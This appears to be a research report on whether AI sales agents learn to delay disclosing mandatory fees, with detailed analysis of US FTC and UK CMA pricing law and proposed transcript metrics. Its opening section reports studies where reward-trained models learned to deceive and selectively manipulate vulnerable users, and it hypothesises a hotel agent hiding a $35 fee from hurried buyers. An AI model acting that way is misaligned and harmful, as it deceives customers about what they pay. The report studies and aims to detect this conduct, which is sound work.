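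Earlier work showed that training on users' reactions can produce manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) rewarded models for positive feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs up, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else properly.

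The models in that study are now old, but the targeting is still relevant to fees that are disclosed late. A hotel agent could learn to quote $185 with fees to guests who ask careful questions and $150 without fees to guests who seem to be in a hurry. Its average disclosure lag might look harmless, and a test with one careful simulated buyer would not reveal the problem.

### Has any agent learned to delay a fee?

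None of the training studies measured when an agent disclosed a fee. Some measured honesty in other ways, and two did not measure it at all.

| What the trained model did | What training rewarded | What researchers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote sales pitches | Being the pitch most simulated customers chose | Deceptive content in one message |
| Bargained over groceries | Its share of the surplus | Honesty about its own price limit |
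| Sold on websites (Javo) | Replies followed by progress towards a sale | False claims, unauthorised offers, pressure, admitting to being an AI |
| Sold cars by phone | Mainly the outcome of the call | Claims that conflicted with customer records |
| Decided when to end calls | Sales, minus the cost of time | Neither honesty nor disclosure |
| Bargained with several buyers | Total profit | Neither honesty nor disclosure |
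| Wrote social media posts | Likes from simulated users | Invented numbers, encouragement of unsafe acts |
| Responded to users | Positive feedback from simulated users | Manipulation and deception |

The closest study examines where sellers put a fee rather than when they mention it. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated a car rental market of six competing companies run by language models. The models' weights did not change, but each company saw its own accounts every period and could adjust its approach. Each set a daily rate and two fees, and chose whether to show each fee on the listing, in a numbered contract clause or in an appendix. A company could also earn a transparency badge by putting both fees on the listing and not making it harder to cancel an add-on.

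On average, 5.6 of the six sellers held the badge. This is encouraging, but it may be because the simulated customers read the contract terms on 82.5% of days, whereas in field studies at most 1% of human shoppers open a licence agreement. Huang and Xiao estimate that a badge was worth about $6.50 to the simulated customers. Sellers gain little from hiding a fee in an appendix when most customers will read it, so the result does not show what the sellers would have done with human customers.

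There is good evidence that rewarding sales, profit or engagement can make a language model less honest, even when nobody rewards deception and the prompt asks for accuracy. This doesn't happen in every case, and dishonesty in the sales pitches rose by only a few per thousand. No study has yet shown an agent learning through training to delay disclosing a fee, but this is weak evidence that agents don't learn it, because nobody seems to have measured it.

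The results on false claims also can't replace a measurement of when a model discloses fees. A model that invents product details might still state every fee immediately, and a model like Javo, which rarely makes unsupported claims, might still state a fee late.

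## How US law judges the timing of disclosure

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main enforcer of US rules on when a seller must disclose a fee. It relies on a broad ban on deception and on narrower rules for particular kinds of sale. A US hotel breaks these rules if its AI agent quotes $150 and doesn't disclose a $35 fee until it has the buyer's card details, even if the buyer sees the $185 total before paying. The ban on deception sets no exact deadline for disclosing a fee, but the rules for subscriptions, hotels and event tickets do.

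### The deception test

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Act doesn't define deception, so the FTC drew a test from its earlier cases and published it in its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983). A practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers.
- The consumers it is likely to mislead are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
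- The misleading point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do.

The FTC treats an omission as deceptive when a true statement, without the missing fact, leads consumers to a reasonable but false belief. The hotel's room rate is $150, but someone who asks what a room costs and reads "$150" will reasonably believe that $150 is the full cost. Materiality is easy to establish because the FTC presumes that information about cost is material.

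A practice is deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, so the FTC doesn't have to show that most buyers got the price wrong. The hotel therefore could not defend itself by pointing to regular guests who know about the fee. But a seller is not liable for every misunderstanding. The FTC gives the example of the few people who might think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

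If a seller targets a particular group, the FTC asks how the practice would affect a reasonable member of that group. This could matter if an agent learned to leave out the fee only when guests seemed to be in a hurry. Hurried guests might not qualify as a group, though, because the FTC decides this case by case and its examples are children, the elderly and the terminally ill.

The FTC also judges the net impression, the overall message a reasonable consumer takes away, rather than individual sentences. One appeals court described this as looking at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". For example, a Listerine label placed a claim about killing germs right before a mention of colds and sore throats. The FTC found that together they implied that Listerine could cure or prevent colds. Each of the hotel agent's sentences is true, but its first quote gives the net impression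 that the room costs $150.

The hotel could argue under this rule that the net impression of the whole conversation is $185. This argument has some support. In one case, the FTC decided that the text of a contest advertisement had corrected a possibly misleading headline, because nobody could enter the contest without reading the text. The hotel's buyer can't miss the $185 either. In general, though, the FTC warns that accurate text may not correct a false headline, and that a later disclosure will not necessarily correct a deceptive first statement.

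### When the first contact is deceptive

In *Resort Car Rental System, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1975), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an FTC order that a car rental business give up the name "Dollar-A-Day". The court ruled that a seller breaks the law by using deception to bring about the first contact, even if the buyer "later becomes fully informed before entering the contract". It added that the public has no duty to investigate whether an advertisement is true.

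The court gave little reasoning for this, but later experiments by StubHub and by Santana and colleagues offer some support. In those experiments, a low first price changed what people bought even though they saw the total before paying.

Offering free cancellation would not excuse the hotel. The FTC rejected a similar defence from the retailer Sears because a money-back guarantee doesn't compensate customers for the time and expense of returning a product. A guarantee that the seller honours can still influence whether the FTC brings a case.

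The first-contact doctrine is not absolute. In the car rental case, the court found that the company's contracts tended to continue the deception, so it did not have to decide whether a contract that clearly corrected the slogan would have been enough. It did, however, cite two earlier appeals decisions for the doctrine. In 1983 the FTC stated the doctrine more cautiously, writing that a deceptive first contact "may" violate the law. Whether a later disclosure is enough depends on whether a substantial number of consumers would still be misled to their detriment.

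It is also unclear how the doctrine applies to a chat. The cases behind it involved advertisements and salespeople who lied to get through the door. If a buyer opens the hotel's chat before seeing any price, the $150 quote did not cause the first contact. The FTC could reply that it judges the whole course of dealing, and that the quote stopped the buyer from looking elsewhere. The hotel's position would be weaker if its advertisements had also quoted $150.

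LendingClub, an online lender, advertised loans with "no hidden fees" but deducted an up-front fee from the money it paid out. With a 5% fee, someone who borrowed $10,000 would receive $9,500 but still owe $10,000. The FTC sued in 2018, alleging that the application mentioned the fee only where borrowers were likely to miss it, such as behind a small symbol that opened a pop-up. LendingClub paid $18 million to settle in 2021.

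An agent that answers "$150, no other charges" when other fees apply would be in much the same position as LendingClub. It would have made a false promise, so the FTC would not have to argue about what "$150" implies. The hotel agent's answer of "$150" alone is a harder case, because the FTC would need to show that reasonable buyers take it to be the full price.

### Intent and unfairness

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a seller meant to deceive anyone. It also doesn't have to prove that anyone was deceived or lost money, as the Ninth Circuit noted in the car rental case. If an agent learned to delay disclosing a fee because delay earned more reward, there may be no email or instruction showing an intent to mislead, but the operator would still be liable.

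Knowledge does affect civil penalties and personal liability. A company owes civil penalties for breaking an FTC rule only if it knew that the rule prohibited its conduct, or the circumstances imply that it knew. An executive is personally liable only if they either took part in the practice or had the authority to control it, and also knew about the deception, were recklessly indifferent to it or deliberately avoided finding out.

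Section 5 also bans unfair practices under a separate test, which does not require that anyone was misled. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

Unfairness fits the hotel's late-disclosed fee less naturally than deception does. The buyer sees $185 before paying and can leave, so the hotel would argue that the buyer could reasonably have avoided the injury. The FTC might answer that the buyer cannot get back the time spent on a search that started from a false price. The evidence that people stay because they overestimate the effort of starting again might help, but arguing that the $150 price was deceptive would be simpler.

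The unfairness test is more useful when a seller omits information without saying anything misleading. The FTC accepts that not every omission is deceptive, even if the missing information would have helped consumers. The agency used unfairness to justify a rule that makes sellers of home insulation disclose how well their product performs on a standard test, because buyers had no other way to compare products.

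### The Amazon Prime ruling

The clearest US ruling on the order of disclosure concerns Amazon Prime, a subscription that includes free delivery. It rests on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, known as ROSCA. This law covers online sales in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement, as when a subscription renews automatically. The seller must

- clearly and conspicuously disclose all material terms before obtaining the customer's billing information,
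- get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and
- provide a simple way to stop the charges.

Amazon offered Prime to customers while they were buying something else. In the checkout sequences that the FTC challenged, customers gave or selected a payment method on one page and saw the terms of Prime on the next. If they then joined, Amazon charged the payment method it already had. On 17 September 2025, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington ruled that Amazon broke the law by collecting payment details before disclosing the terms. The judge decided the point without a trial because no reasonable jury could have found for Amazon.

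Amazon argued that it had complied with ROSCA because it disclosed Prime's terms before customers agreed to let it use their billing information for Prime. The court replied that ROSCA requires disclosure earlier, before the seller obtains that information. Amazon also argued that the terms appeared throughout its website and advertisements. The court found that this evidence did not show whether customers saw the terms before or after Amazon obtained their billing information.

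Under the ruling, a seller may still offer to fill in a customer's saved card details, as long as the customer makes that choice after seeing the terms. An agent that sells a subscription to a returning customer should therefore state the price and renewal terms before asking whether to use the saved card.

The judge left it to a jury to decide whether Amazon's disclosures were clear and conspicuous. The FTC pointed out, for example, that one page called Prime "FREE" four times, while Amazon had experts and studies suggesting that customers understood the pages. But images of the pages were enough to establish the order. A chat transcript records order just as well, so late disclosure may be easier to prove than unclear disclosure.

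The judge also ruled that two Amazon executives, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, would be personally liable for the company's violations. Both had authority over how customers joined and left Prime and had received reports about the problems. Lindsay knew that changes to a sign-up button had reduced how many people joined unintentionally. A manager who read test results showing that a sales agent delayed disclosing fees, and left the agent running, could be similarly liable.

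Amazon settled on 25 September 2025, two days after opening arguments. According to the FTC, the company agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it sued, called the amount "a drop in the bucket for Amazon". Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reported that the company and its executives admitted no guilt. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) notes that Amazon must now disclose all material terms of Prime's automatic renewal before it collects billing information.

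The $2.5 billion settlement also covered claims about consent and cancellation, so it doesn't measure what late disclosure alone costs a company. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed the ruling on timing, and other district courts don't have to follow it. ROSCA would apply if the hotel's agent sold a membership that renewed every year, but not if it sold a single night.

### The rule on hotel and ticket fees

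The newer Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees, which took effect on 12 May 2025, sets an earlier deadline than ROSCA and does cover the hotel. It applies to live-event tickets and short-term lodging, including holiday homes, and to the resellers, travel agents and platforms that advertise them. It doesn't cover ordinary rented housing or, in general, film screenings. The FTC first proposed a rule for every industry, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Issues FAQs on Fees Rule* (2025). UK rules on total prices, by contrast, still apply to most consumer sales.

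A business that gives any price must clearly and conspicuously give the total price, and must make it more prominent than other prices. The total price includes every mandatory charge that the business knows about and can calculate. It can exclude taxes and other government charges, shipping, and optional extras, but the business must disclose these, along with the final amount, before it asks for payment.

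In the *Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees Frequently Asked Questions*, FTC staff give an example very close to the one in this report. A resort that charges $199 a night and a mandatory $39 daily fee must include the fee in its total price. A hotel that drops a fee for guests who notice and complain still can't call it optional. It also can't leave a towel fee out of the total, because guests expect towels to come with the room. These answers are the staff's view and don't bind the FTC's commissioners, but they make it fairly easy to judge the hotel agent's possible replies.

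| What the agent does | Does it comply? |
|---|---|
| Quotes $150 and states the $35 fee after taking the card | No |
| Quotes "$150 plus a mandatory $35 fee" | No, because it doesn't give the total |
| Quotes "$185, including $35 for the pool and internet" | Yes |
| Quotes $185, then gives the city tax and the final amount before asking for payment | Yes |
| Quotes $150 when the fee applies only at weekends, then $185 once the buyer picks a Saturday | Probably, if weekday rooms really are available at $150 |

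Partitioned pricing can therefore break the rule even when the disclosure lag is zero. The agent may list the fee separately, but it must also show the buyer the total, more prominently than the parts.

The guidance also fits chat and voice agents fairly well. In interactive media, the disclosure must be unavoidable, so a link to the hotel's policies would not be enough. A spoken offer needs a spoken disclosure, at a speed and volume that ordinary people can follow. It is unclear whether an agent that asks for a card "to secure the room" is already asking for payment. If it is, the agent must state the city tax before asking for the card. ROSCA avoids this problem because its deadline is the moment the seller obtains billing information.

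### Enforcement by late 2026

The FTC kept the rule after Andrew Ferguson became chair in 2025 and has enforced it against StubHub, the ticket site that ran the 2015 experiment on late fees. Days after the rule took effect, the FTC warned StubHub of possible penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (Frankfurt Kurnit, *Junk Fees Under Fire*). In April 2026, StubHub agreed to pay $10 million over the FTC's allegation that it had not disclosed mandatory fees until the final checkout screen (Bloomberg Law, *Stubhub to Pay $10 Million in FTC Ticket Prices Case*, 2026).

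StubHub's alleged motive was to profit from the release of the National Football League's 2025 schedule, according to Front Office Sports' *StubHub to Pay $10M to Settle FTC Case Over NFL Ticket Fees* (2026). StubHub told Fox 29 that the settlement covered just three days in May 2025, when some listings may have left out fees. The *StubHub Order* (2026) records that the company neither admits nor denies the allegations. The case settled, so it didn't test the rule in court, but it suggests that even a short delay in complying can be expensive.

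The FTC also charged StubHub under Section 5, arguing in the *StubHub Complaint* that misrepresenting the total price of any good or service had long been illegal. On this view, the new rule only spells out for hotels and tickets what the ban on deception already required of everyone. The rule still matters in practice because the FTC generally can't obtain a civil penalty for a first violation of Section 5 alone.

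The FTC has applied the same idea outside hotels and tickets. In October 2026 it settled with the Greenway group of car dealers over advertised prices that allegedly left out mandatory fees, and sued the retailer Lens.com over similar claims about contact lenses. It also warned 24 large health care companies that an incomplete price can be deceptive. The law firm Wiley describes all three actions in its *Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)*. Wiley reports that Greenway agreed to change its practices and does not mention a payment.

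In September 2026, the fuel card company FleetCor and its chief executive agreed to pay $100 million over claims that included charging small businesses undisclosed fees, according to Newsroom America. Law360's *Travel App Hopper To Pay $35M To Settle FTC Fee Complaint* reported that Hopper agreed to pay $35 million. In November, Money Talks News' *The FTC Just Went After 3 Companies for Hidden Fees* (2026) reported cases about a fee hidden in the rent and a 99-cent charge on takeaway food. Nearly all of these are settlements or allegations, so they are better evidence of what the FTC will pursue than of what a court would decide.

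### Are the tests too vague?

Amazon argued that ROSCA was unconstitutionally vague because it doesn't define a "simple" way to cancel and because "clearly and conspicuously" gives businesses no real standard. The district court disagreed because a law that regulates business is unconstitutionally vague only if it amounts to no standard at all, and other federal laws use the same "clear and conspicuous" wording. Amazon had also told the court earlier in the case that ROSCA was a "clear statute".

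That answers the constitutional argument but not the practical one. The same judge left it to a jury to decide whether Amazon's disclosures were clear, and a small business can't get a jury's answer before it launches a chatbot. The problem is worse under Section 5, which doesn't specify how many turns an agent may wait before disclosing a fee or how prominent the fee must be. Two careful lawyers could disagree about whether an agent may legally quote $150 in one message and add the $35 in the next.

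For mandatory fees, however, a business can avoid most of this uncertainty by giving the total in the first quote. The vagueness mainly affects sellers that want to wait as long as the law allows. Complaints about vagueness are fairer for other material terms. A hotel has dozens of conditions, and an agent that recited them all in its first message would be useless, so somebody has to judge which ones a reasonable buyer needs early.

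### When the seller is an AI agent

Section 5 makes no exception for software. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Ferguson argued that existing law applies to AI agents and that companies should not describe agents in human terms to escape liability. He suggested that if somebody tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports the remarks in *A view from DC* (2026) and calls them the administration's clearest message yet on the subject.

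Ferguson's comparison works best when the operator told the agent to hide the fee. An agent may instead have learned from sales rewards to delay disclosing the fee, without anyone asking it to. Under Section 5 the result should be the same, because the FTC doesn't need to prove intent and the hotel is responsible for the prices it quotes to customers. Other laws may be harder to apply. Law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are not well equipped for autonomous agents. The main federal hacking law requires a person to access a computer intentionally.

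Ferguson has also been a leading critic of the FTC's reach in this area. In 2024 the agency acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson dissented, arguing that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that consumers can't avoid. He objected to punishing a developer for other people's possible misuse of a general-purpose tool. By the end of 2025, with Ferguson as chair, the FTC had cancelled the order against Rytr.

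This criticism has some force when the target is the company that built the underlying language model, which may know nothing about the hotel or its fees. It has much less force when the target is the hotel, which chose the agent, gave it the prices and received the money. The buyers who saw $150 are also real customers rather than possible future victims. A firm that trained the agent on sales and supplied it to the hotel falls somewhere in between, and the Rytr dispute doesn't settle how the FTC would treat it.

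The FTC's fee cases described above concern websites, advertisements and human sellers, so they don't show how it would handle an agent that delays a fee in conversation. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold conversational sales agents to small businesses, over the company's own promises of earnings and refunds, not over anything its agents told customers. The investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR that Zweifel-Keegan describes reportedly focuses on safety controls, data handling and agents that escaped their test environments.

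In August 2026 the FTC warned in a proposed policy on personalised pricing that companies could break the law by using personal data to set different prices according to what they think each shopper will pay, CBS News reported in *FTC says "personalized pricing" based on consumer data could violate the law*. If an agent quoted $185 to careful guests and $150 to hurried ones but charged everybody $185, it would be personalising the disclosure and not the price. The warning would not clearly apply, though the ordinary deception test would.

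Ferguson also remarked that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan takes this to mean that companies will need permanent logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. That is one lawyer's reading of a remark, not a legal requirement. Such a log could also miss a habit the agent learned in training. The hotel's log might show only that a manager told the agent to sell rooms. The FTC would need the conversations to see that the agent took the card before it mentioned the fee.

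## How UK law judges the timing of disclosure

UK law requires a business to give the total price the first time it quotes a consumer a price for a product. The hotel agent would therefore break the law in its first reply by quoting $150 without the $35 fee, even if it disclosed the fee four turns later. The rule comes from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has enforced it since April 2025 and can fine a business without going to court first. The Act also covers offers that foreign businesses direct at UK consumers.

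### What counts as an invitation to purchase

A business must include the total price, with taxes and other mandatory charges, in every "invitation to purchase". This means information for a consumer that indicates what a product is and what it costs, and enables them to decide whether to buy it or to make some other decision about it. The business must give the total price clearly, in good time and where the consumer is likely to see it. Otherwise the law may treat the price as missing.

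The CMA's official guidance on price transparency, *Unfair commercial practices* (2025, CMA209), interprets the definition of an invitation to purchase broadly. Its examples include price tags, restaurant menus, promotional text messages and items in an online basket. Even a poster in a train carriage can qualify, although people can't buy directly from it. None of the examples is a chat message, but "A double room is $150 a night" easily fits the definition because it names a product and a price, and the buyer can use it to decide whether to continue.

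One purchase usually involves several invitations to purchase, and each must state the total price. An agent that correctly quoted $185 at the start could still break this rule in the fourth turn by asking for a card to secure "your $150 room". The hotel might have a defence, since the law doesn't treat information as missing if it is already apparent from the context. That defence would be stronger two messages after the $185 quote than twenty.

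An agent can also avoid making an invitation to purchase by waiting to give a price. The CMA accepts that a business may wait until it knows enough to calculate the total, as removal companies often do. A hotel agent could ask for the dates, number of guests and room type before mentioning any price, so the buyer would have no false price in mind. The rule is aimed at low prices given before the full price, rather than at late prices in general.

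### Why the CMA need not prove a changed decision

The CMA does not have to show that leaving out the total price changed anybody's decision. Its *Final Infringement Notice* (2026) against AA Driving School and BSM Driving School concerns two schools owned by one company, the AA, which sold driving lessons online and added a mandatory £3 booking fee. The CMA had to find that the AA's conduct was a commercial practice, had a connection to the UK, harmed consumers collectively and broke one of a list of consumer laws. Leaving the total price out of an invitation to purchase was enough to break the law.

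The CMA relied on the scale of the practice to establish collective harm. The two websites showed every visitor the incomplete price, and about 90,000 people bought lessons during the period. The CMA made no finding that any of them would have chosen another school, which would have been hard to prove for a £3 fee on a £70 package. Evidence about buyers' choices can still affect the size of a fine, because the CMA considers how much harm a practice caused.

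The law is less strict about some other material terms. The hotel agent might give the correct price but wait until it has the customer's card details to mention the building work beside the pool. The Act requires an invitation to purchase to include certain facts besides the price. If the building work isn't one of them, the CMA would have to rely on the general ban on misleading omissions and show that the omission was likely to change consumers' decisions. Experiments like those by Santana and colleagues would be much more useful here than in a case about a missing fee.

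### Fees that depend on the buyer's choices

Some totals depend on facts that only the buyer can supply. If the nature of the product makes the total impossible to calculate in advance, the business must explain how to work it out, and the explanation must be as prominent as the price. For a hotel that charged its $35 fee only at weekends, the agent's first reply could be "$150 a night, or $185 on Fridays and Saturdays". Once the buyer gives the dates, the agent must state the total for them.

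The CMA gives a similar example of what not to do. A hotel's website shows a room at £100 a night, and a customer enters the dates of a two-night weekend stay. The site shows a total of £200 and leads the customer through several pages of optional extras. It then adds a weekend surcharge of £25 a night, which brings the total to £250. The site could have calculated the surcharge as soon as the customer entered the dates.

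The exception for prices that a business can't calculate is narrow. A booking or administration fee rarely depends on the nature of the product, and the CMA expects businesses to set such fees so that they can calculate the total in advance. A hotel therefore couldn't justify disclosing a fee late by making its fees complicated. The Act also makes some allowance for the limits of a medium, such as the length of a radio advertisement. A chat message has room for a price, and the CMA thinks these limits will rarely excuse a missing one because a single figure fits almost anywhere.

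Local taxes must normally be in the total too, even when the guest pays them at the front desk in a foreign currency. In one of the CMA's examples, a family of two adults and two children searches for a seven-night cottage stay that costs £950. A local tax of £2 per adult per night adds £28, so the search results should show £978. The US rule on hotel fees lets an agent add such taxes later.

### Delivery charges

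Delivery is harder to include in the total price because one charge may cover several products. A delivery charge is mandatory if the customer cannot get the product without paying it. If the only choice is between standard and next-day delivery and both cost money, the charge is still mandatory, and the total must include the cheaper one. If the customer can collect the product for free, the shop may show the delivery charge separately but must still mention it.

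Suppose a shop charges £5.99 per order, and a customer wants a lamp for £25 and plates for £30. Adding the charge to both prices would count it twice. The CMA therefore lets the shop show the basic prices next to a clear explanation of the charge, as long as a prominent running total includes the charge. The running total would be £30.99 after the customer adds the lamp and £60.99 after the plates. An AI shopping assistant could do much the same by stating the new total whenever the customer adds an item.

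In its response to the draft guidance, the British Retail Consortium argued that the CMA should consider the whole transaction, not only the product, when deciding whether a shop can calculate a charge in advance. This is partly a complaint about the Act, which itself refers to "the nature of the product". The Consortium also worried, reasonably, that a total that keeps changing could confuse customers.

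Many shops changed their practices after the Act came into force, but not all of them did. In the CMA's *Online retailers* (2026), an open letter of 2 November, the regulator reminded shops to include mandatory delivery fees in the first price they show. Wraight (2026), in *CMA tells online retailers to show mandatory delivery fees*, lists four practices that the CMA is looking for:

- product prices that leave out mandatory delivery
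- basket totals that leave it out
- information about optional delivery that is missing or hidden behind links and menus
- no information about delivery until late in the checkout

The letter explains existing law and doesn't create new duties. It also covers marketplaces, comparison sites and search engines, where an incomplete price can change which offer looks cheapest. *UK competition regulator tells retailers to show mandatory delivery fees upfront* (Nordqvist, 2026) compares a £30 item with a £5 delivery charge to a £33 item that includes delivery. An AI agent that ranked them by price before delivery would recommend the more expensive one.

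### Where the fee appeared in the first cases

The AA case shows how closely the CMA looks at the order in which customers see prices and fees. A new customer who chose a two-hour package saw £70 on the page for selecting lessons and £70 again on the booking summary. A £3 fee appeared only on the final payment page, where the price rose to £73.

When the CMA opened its investigation in November 2025, the AA began mentioning the fee on the first two pages but did not add it to the price. A customer who chose ten hours of lessons saw £350 and a separate £3 fee, and saw the £353 total only on the payment page. The CMA found that this still broke the law. Opening with "$150 plus a mandatory $35 fee" would therefore break UK law as well as the US fee rule.

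The AA admitted the breach and paid a fine of £4.2 million, after a 40% discount for settling. According to the CMA, the AA also had to refund more than £760,000. The refunds covered the whole booking fee, so customers paid only the price they had first seen. The fine was more than five times the refunds, partly because the CMA based it on the parent company's turnover of £1.45 billion.

In June 2026, the CMA found that StubHub UK had added mandatory delivery and service fees at the final stage of checkout for some purchases between April and December 2025. The company was fined £889,200 and had to refund more than £590,000 to 51,350 customers. *StubHub Fined £900k for Hidden Ticket Fees as CMA Refunds 50,000 Fans* (Young, 2026) reports that the company is not affiliated with the US-listed StubHub, which the FTC pursued.

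*DMCCA penalty #3*, by the law firm TLT, reports that the CMA fined StubHub UK even though the company blamed an isolated platform error and said its site is designed to show all fees at the start. A hotel whose AI agent had learned to delay a fee might also be fined, since the CMA did not have to establish intent in the AA case. But the CMA considers how blameworthy a business was when it sets a fine, and TLT thinks the error may partly explain why StubHub UK's fine was smaller than the AA's.

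On 19 November 2026 the CMA (2026) provisionally found that three websites run by viagogo, another ticket resale business, had added mandatory costs, such as taxes and booking fees, at later stages of the checkout. The company can inspect the evidence, respond and attend a hearing before the CMA decides whether it broke the law, and it could then appeal to a court. It is the first business to reach this stage under the new powers without seeking a settlement. The AA and StubHub UK both gave up their right to appeal, so viagogo's case may be the first real test of the CMA's reading of the Act.

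### Extras that the seller selects in advance

Marks Electrical, an online appliance retailer, also paid a fine in June 2026, because its website automatically added paid services, such as recycling an old appliance, unless the customer removed them. This was not drip pricing, since the services were optional and the total price did not have to include them. But regulations from 2013 require a customer's express consent to extra payments, and Slaughter and May's *CMA settles with Marks Electrical over investigation* explains that a business can't infer consent from a customer's failure to untick a box.

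A hotel agent would do something similar if it wrote "I've added breakfast for $20, let me know if you don't want it". If this appeared in its first message with the correct total, a check on the timing of disclosure would find nothing wrong, so a reviewer would have to look for the buyer's agreement. If the $20 were mandatory, agreement would not be enough, because the agent should have included it in the first price.

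Marks Electrical was one of eight businesses that the CMA began investigating in November 2025, when it also sent advisory letters to 100 others about their fees and sales tactics. Only five of the eight investigations concerned mandatory fees, according to a list by the law firm Mills & Reeve. The CMA had settled seven of the eight by mid-October 2026, according to Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*. The figures for Marks Electrical come from the company's *Conclusion of CMA Investigation*.

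| Business | What the CMA investigated | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AA and BSM driving schools | Mandatory booking fee | Settled: £4.2 million fine, over £760,000 in refunds |
| StubHub UK | Mandatory ticket fees | Settled: £889,200 fine, over £590,000 in refunds |
| Marks Electrical | Extras selected in advance | Settled: £0.7 million fine, about £0.6 million in refunds |
| Gold's Gym | Joining fee left out of the advertised price | Settled |
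| Wayfair | Time-limited sales | Settled |
| Appliances Direct | Time-limited sales and extras selected in advance | Settled |
| viagogo | Mandatory ticket fees | Provisional finding only |

The settlements with Gold's Gym, Wayfair and the owner of Appliances Direct totalled more than £6 million in fines and £440,000 in redress. Cochrane, who runs consumer protection at the CMA, writes that newer investigations into Virgin Atlantic, Trainline and Red Driving School also concern complete and accurate pricing.

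### How the UK and US rules differ

Where the US has several rules, the UK has one broad rule about the total price.

| Law | When the duty arises | What the regulator must prove | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on deception | No fixed deadline, though the first contact can already be deceptive | Reasonable consumers were likely to be misled about something material | Most consumer goods and services |
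| US law on online subscriptions (ROSCA) | Before the seller obtains billing information | The seller obtained it before disclosing all material terms | Subscriptions that renew automatically, and similar sales |
| US rule on hotel and ticket fees | Whenever a business gives a price, though taxes can wait until just before payment | The total was missing, unclear or less prominent than another price | Short-term lodging and live-event tickets |
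| UK 2024 Act | Whenever a business gives a consumer a product and its price | The total was missing, and the practice harmed consumers collectively | Goods, services and digital content for consumers |

For a hotel room, UK and US rules lead to nearly the same result, apart from taxes. They differ more for driving lessons, which the US fee rule doesn't cover. The FTC would have to argue that a £70 quote misled reasonable people about the cost, whereas the CMA only had to show that the quote left out £3. The UK can also fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for a first breach, which the FTC generally can't do under the deception ban alone.

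The UK rule is easier to apply to a conversation because it doesn't require anyone to judge what the buyer believed. But it treats even a trivial delay as a breach. A hotel's agent that wrote "$150" and followed it a second later with "so $185 with the resort fee" would mislead almost no one. The hotel could argue that the two messages were a single invitation to purchase, but it would be safer to put $185 in the first message.

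### What the CMA expects from businesses that use AI agents

None of these cases involved a sales conversation, but the CMA has explained how it thinks consumer law applies to one. Under its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026), a business is responsible for its AI agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A hotel that bought its sales agent could not blame the supplier's training for the missing $35. The CMA advises businesses to discuss compliance with suppliers before buying.

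The guidance also covers omissions, as it says businesses should prompt their agents to avoid misleading customers "both through what they do and do not say". In its example of an agent that runs a marketing campaign, prices must include all unavoidable charges. SCL's *CMA issues guidance on agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) reports that the CMA also published research on how AI agents could affect consumers, how the law applies and what businesses should do about the risks.

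When Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent that acts for its user, in the UK on 24 November 2026, the CMA (2026) wrote that people using an agent need "the right information at the right time". It was referring to the agent's own risks and permissions, not to fees that a seller quotes to the agent. The Act defines an invitation to purchase as information provided to a consumer, so it is less clear whether a $150 quote from a hotel's agent to a guest's agent counts if no human reads the message. The quote would presumably count if the guest later saw it in a summary, but the CMA's statement doesn't address the question.

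The CMA expects businesses to test an agent before deploying it and to fix any problems they find. After deployment, they should regularly check that it complies with consumer law, have a person with suitable experience review its work, and act quickly if something goes wrong. For example, they might change its prompts or the steps it follows, though that might not undo behaviour learned in training.

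The guidance leaves most testing details to the business. It doesn't specify what to measure, how many conversations to test, how often to repeat the tests, how many failures are acceptable, whether simulated buyers are good enough, or whether a person must read every conversation. These gaps matter because a small test can easily miss an occasional fault. If an agent left out the fee in 3% of conversations, a test of five conversations would miss the omission about 86% of the time.

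The CMA names two testing methods, A/B testing and unit testing, which checks one small part of a system at a time. A unit test could check that the agent's first quote is $185. An A/B test would have to count missing fees as well as bookings, or it might favour the version that discloses the fee late. Even a business that tests carefully remains responsible if its agent breaks the law.

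## Scoring a sales conversation against the legal tests

A reviewer can check whether a sales conversation meets most US and UK legal requirements on the timing of disclosure by using the transcript, the seller's price list, a list of material terms and a record of when the buyer handed over payment details. A hotel agent that mentions its $35 fee only after taking a card would pass checks for false statements and for full disclosure by the end of the conversation, but would fail two checks based on the legal deadlines for disclosure.

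### From legal rules to measurements

| Legal rule | What the reviewer records | Origin of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| UK 2024 Act and US rule on hotel and ticket fees: a business that gives a price must give the total | Whether each message that quotes a price gives the total | New proposal |
| US law on online subscriptions: material terms come before billing information | Whether each material term appears before the buyer gives payment details | New proposal |
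| US ban on deception: the overall impression must not mislead | The belief gap at the commitment point | Adapted from a published measure of listeners' beliefs |
| No exact equivalent | The disclosure lag | Adapted from published turn-by-turn labels |

The total-price check applies to every message that contains a price, not just the first. The reviewer compares each of these messages with the price list and doesn't need to know what the buyer was thinking.

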